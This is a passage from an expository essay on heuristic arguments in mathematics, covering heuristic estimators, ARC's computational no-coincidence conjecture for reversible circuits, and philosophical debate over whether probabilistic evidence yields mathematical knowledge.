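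We also cannot require every true sentence to have a decisive argument, meaning one that keeps its probability near 1 whatever anyone adds later. Let G be the sentence "G has no decisive argument". If G were false, it would have a decisive argument, so its true negation could not have one. So G must be true, and it has no decisive argument. (Christiano and colleagues claim the same for a weaker requirement, that further arguments can always bring a true sentence back near 1. But an estimator that sides with the longest argument could meet that requirement.)

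They mainly hope for something more modest, an estimator for which no arguments can permanently push the probability of a true sentence towards 0. Con(ZFC) is a hard case, because there are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each has its own chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly will. They suggest a counterargument: for each finite set of its axioms, ZFC proves that set consistent, and ZFC also proves that it can always do this. An estimator that treated the existence of an argument as a reason for belief might then give Con(ZFC) a probability near 1. They call this speculative, and the argument is weaker than one would like, because PA plus "PA is inconsistent" also proves each finite set of its own axioms consistent, yet proves that the whole theory is inconsistent.

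A later paper from this line of work, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Unlike a heuristic estimator, a logical inductor would not change its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone pointed out the heuristic argument for it. Christiano and colleagues expect that the inductor would eventually learn to trust such arguments from their track record.

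### Does every coincidence have a reason?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that among the primes up to a given number, usually slightly more leave remainder 3 than remainder 1 when divided by 4. The explanation is that primes and their powers together should split roughly evenly between the two remainders. The squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so the primes themselves leave remainder 3 slightly more often.

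*A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a conjecture about circuits. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group that also published the work on heuristic estimators. A reversible circuit maps each string of 3n bits to a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. A circuit is called special if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and if the strings were shuffled at random, each would have a 2^(−n) chance of giving such an output. The probability that none would is about e^(−2^n), which for n = 10 is about 10^(−445).

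Some circuits, such as the one that flips every bit, are special for an obvious reason. The conjecture is that a fast algorithm V can check such reasons in general. Every special circuit must have a reasonably short advice string that makes V accept it, while for 99% of random circuits no advice works. If V had to reject every circuit that isn't special, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that whenever "yes" answers have short certificates, "no" answers have them too. Most complexity theorists doubt that. The 1% allowance lets V accept circuits that are only plausibly special. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of being special, so V has to accept it for that reason alone if there is no better one.

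The principle does not require a reason for every unlikely event. ARC's Jacob Hilton explains that about 1,000 possibilities take 10 bits to specify, so if each has a 1% chance, we should expect about 10 of them to occur for no reason. Conway's permutation is also consistent with the principle, because the outrageous coincidence would be if repeatedly applying the permutation to 8 eventually led back to 8.

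Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC thinks that if it is true, ZFC probably can't settle it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit is special by chance. The evidence so far is slight. Eric Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small circuits, the special ones had very obvious structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (March 2025) showed that a plausible extra assumption yields a stronger version. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for neural networks, which are closer to ARC's practical interests. Using an approximation, it finds that very wide random networks behave like random functions exactly when the function applied at each unit is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. It leaves open whether its version is true. ARC has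 since moved to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

### Could this be knowledge?

Kurt Gödel thought that we could already estimate probabilities for some general statements about numbers. MacFie quotes his example, that for each n there is a nonzero digit between the nth and n²th digits of pi, and George Boolos's question about how far we would have to check before the probability exceeded 0.999. We can estimate this by treating the unchecked digits as random. For n = 2, there is only one digit to check, and it is not zero. For n = 3, there are five digits, which are all zero with probability 1/100,000, and the chances for larger n are far smaller. The probability is therefore about 0.99999 after checking only n = 2. MacFie doubts that such figures can be objective, because they depend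 on which family of questions we take the statement to belong to, and Boklan and Conway's trouble with Fermat numbers supports his doubt.

Alan Baker argued in 2007 that checked cases give little support to a statement about all numbers, because every case we can check is small. A heuristic estimate partly avoids this objection, since it covers the large cases too and often assigns a lower probability of failure as the numbers grow. But our confidence in the random models behind these estimates also comes partly from checking them against small numbers, and Maier's theorem shows that a model can fit the data and still fail for larger numbers.

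Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good reason to reject probabilistic proofs, such as randomised tests for prime numbers, because the chance of error in such a proof can be lower than the chance of a mistake in a long ordinary one. Conway makes a similar point about his permutation, noting that published proofs contain fallacies far more often than one time in 10^399. The comparison is fair for a randomised test, because its error bound is a theorem, but Conway's figure leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

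Kenny Easwaran replied to Fallis in 2009 that an ordinary proof is transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced by reading it, without trusting the author. Readers of a randomised test have to trust that the author chose the numbers at random. A heuristic argument is easier to check because anyone can repeat every step, but readers cannot tell from the argument alone whether the author knew of a correlation and left it out.

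Alexander Paseau argued in 2015 that non-deductive evidence can give mathematicians knowledge, although most of them say they know only what someone has proved. If knowledge requires a reliable method, his case depends on how often heuristic arguments are right. Christiano and colleagues sampled from a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. This shows how widely the method applies, but not how reliable it is, because the problems are still open. A better test of reliability would be to collect predictions that mathematicians made on heuristic grounds before anyone had a proof, and count how many turned out to be true.
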